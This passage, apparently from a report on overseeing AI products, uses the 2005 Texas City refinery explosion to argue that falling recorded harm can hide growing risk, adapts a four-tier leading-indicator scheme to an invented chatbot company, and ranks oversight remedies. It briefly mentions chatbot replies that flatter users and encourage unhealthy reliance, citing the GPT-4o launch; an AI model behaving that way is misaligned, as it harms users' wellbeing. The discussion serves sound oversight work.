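BP's refinery in Texas City is a well-known industrial example of a company watching the wrong number. On March 23, 2005, an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers were restarting a unit and had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Their gauge showed less than 10 feet of liquid, and falling, when the real level was about 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not sound.

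The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that the refinery's injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history. That rate mostly reflected common accidents such as falls and cuts, which have little to do with whether a tower is about to overflow. It was also the only safety measure in the site's bonus plan for 2003 and 2004, so managers had a reason to improve it. A separate panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of major accidents.

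The refinery's main safety measure left out data that could have given a better warning. Investigators found eight earlier releases of flammable material from the same unit's vent stack, and the tower had overfilled during most of its recent startups. None of these incidents had caused an explosion.

The industry has since adopted more leading indicators, measures that can change before anyone is hurt. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard with four tiers. The last column adapts those tiers to the invented chatbot.

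| Tier | At a refinery | At the chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A major leak, fire or explosion | A death or serious injury linked to the chatbot |
| 2 | A smaller leak | A less serious harm to a user |
| 3 | A tower filled past its safe limit, or a relief valve that had to open | Replies that encourage unhealthy reliance |
| 4 | Overdue inspections and repairs | Overdue trend reviews, failed test signals and unread samples |

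The fourth tier is the most useful addition for slow risks because it shows whether people are doing the work that would reveal them. A missed review would be as visible on the dashboard as an open alert. But staff could improve the figure by rushing through reviews, just as they can close alerts without much thought.

Texas City is strong evidence that danger can grow unnoticed while recorded harm falls. The evidence that leading indicators prevent disasters is much weaker, because major accidents are too rare at any one plant to show whether the indicators helped. Refinery engineers also know how an overfilled tower leads to an explosion, but nobody understands nearly as well how a flattering reply contributes to a user's dependence on AI. An AI company could therefore choose an indicator that has little connection to the harm.

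### Ranking the remedies

No published study has tested any of these remedies on human overseers of AI. The ranking below gives more weight to measured results and sound arithmetic than to expert opinion or promises.

| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random sampling | The arithmetic shows how likely a sample is to include a case | Readers may not recognize it |
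| 2 | Scheduled reviews | Hospital trials of control charts, which reduced harm | Reviews can omit the same risks as a dashboard |
| 3 | Leading indicators | Texas City, where earlier warning signs existed | Little proof that they prevent major accidents |
| 4 | Separate teams | Decades of experience in US intelligence | No controlled comparison, and a risk of isolation |
| 5 | Authority for qualitative concerns | The GPT-4o launch, in which testers' doubts proved right | No known case of OpenAI using it to block a launch |

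A remedy with a low rank can still be important. Random sampling has the strongest evidence behind it but would have done little about GPT-4o, because OpenAI's testers had already sensed a problem but lacked the authority to stop the launch. A company with little money could start by having staff read a few hundred conversations a month and meet regularly with someone who can delay a release.
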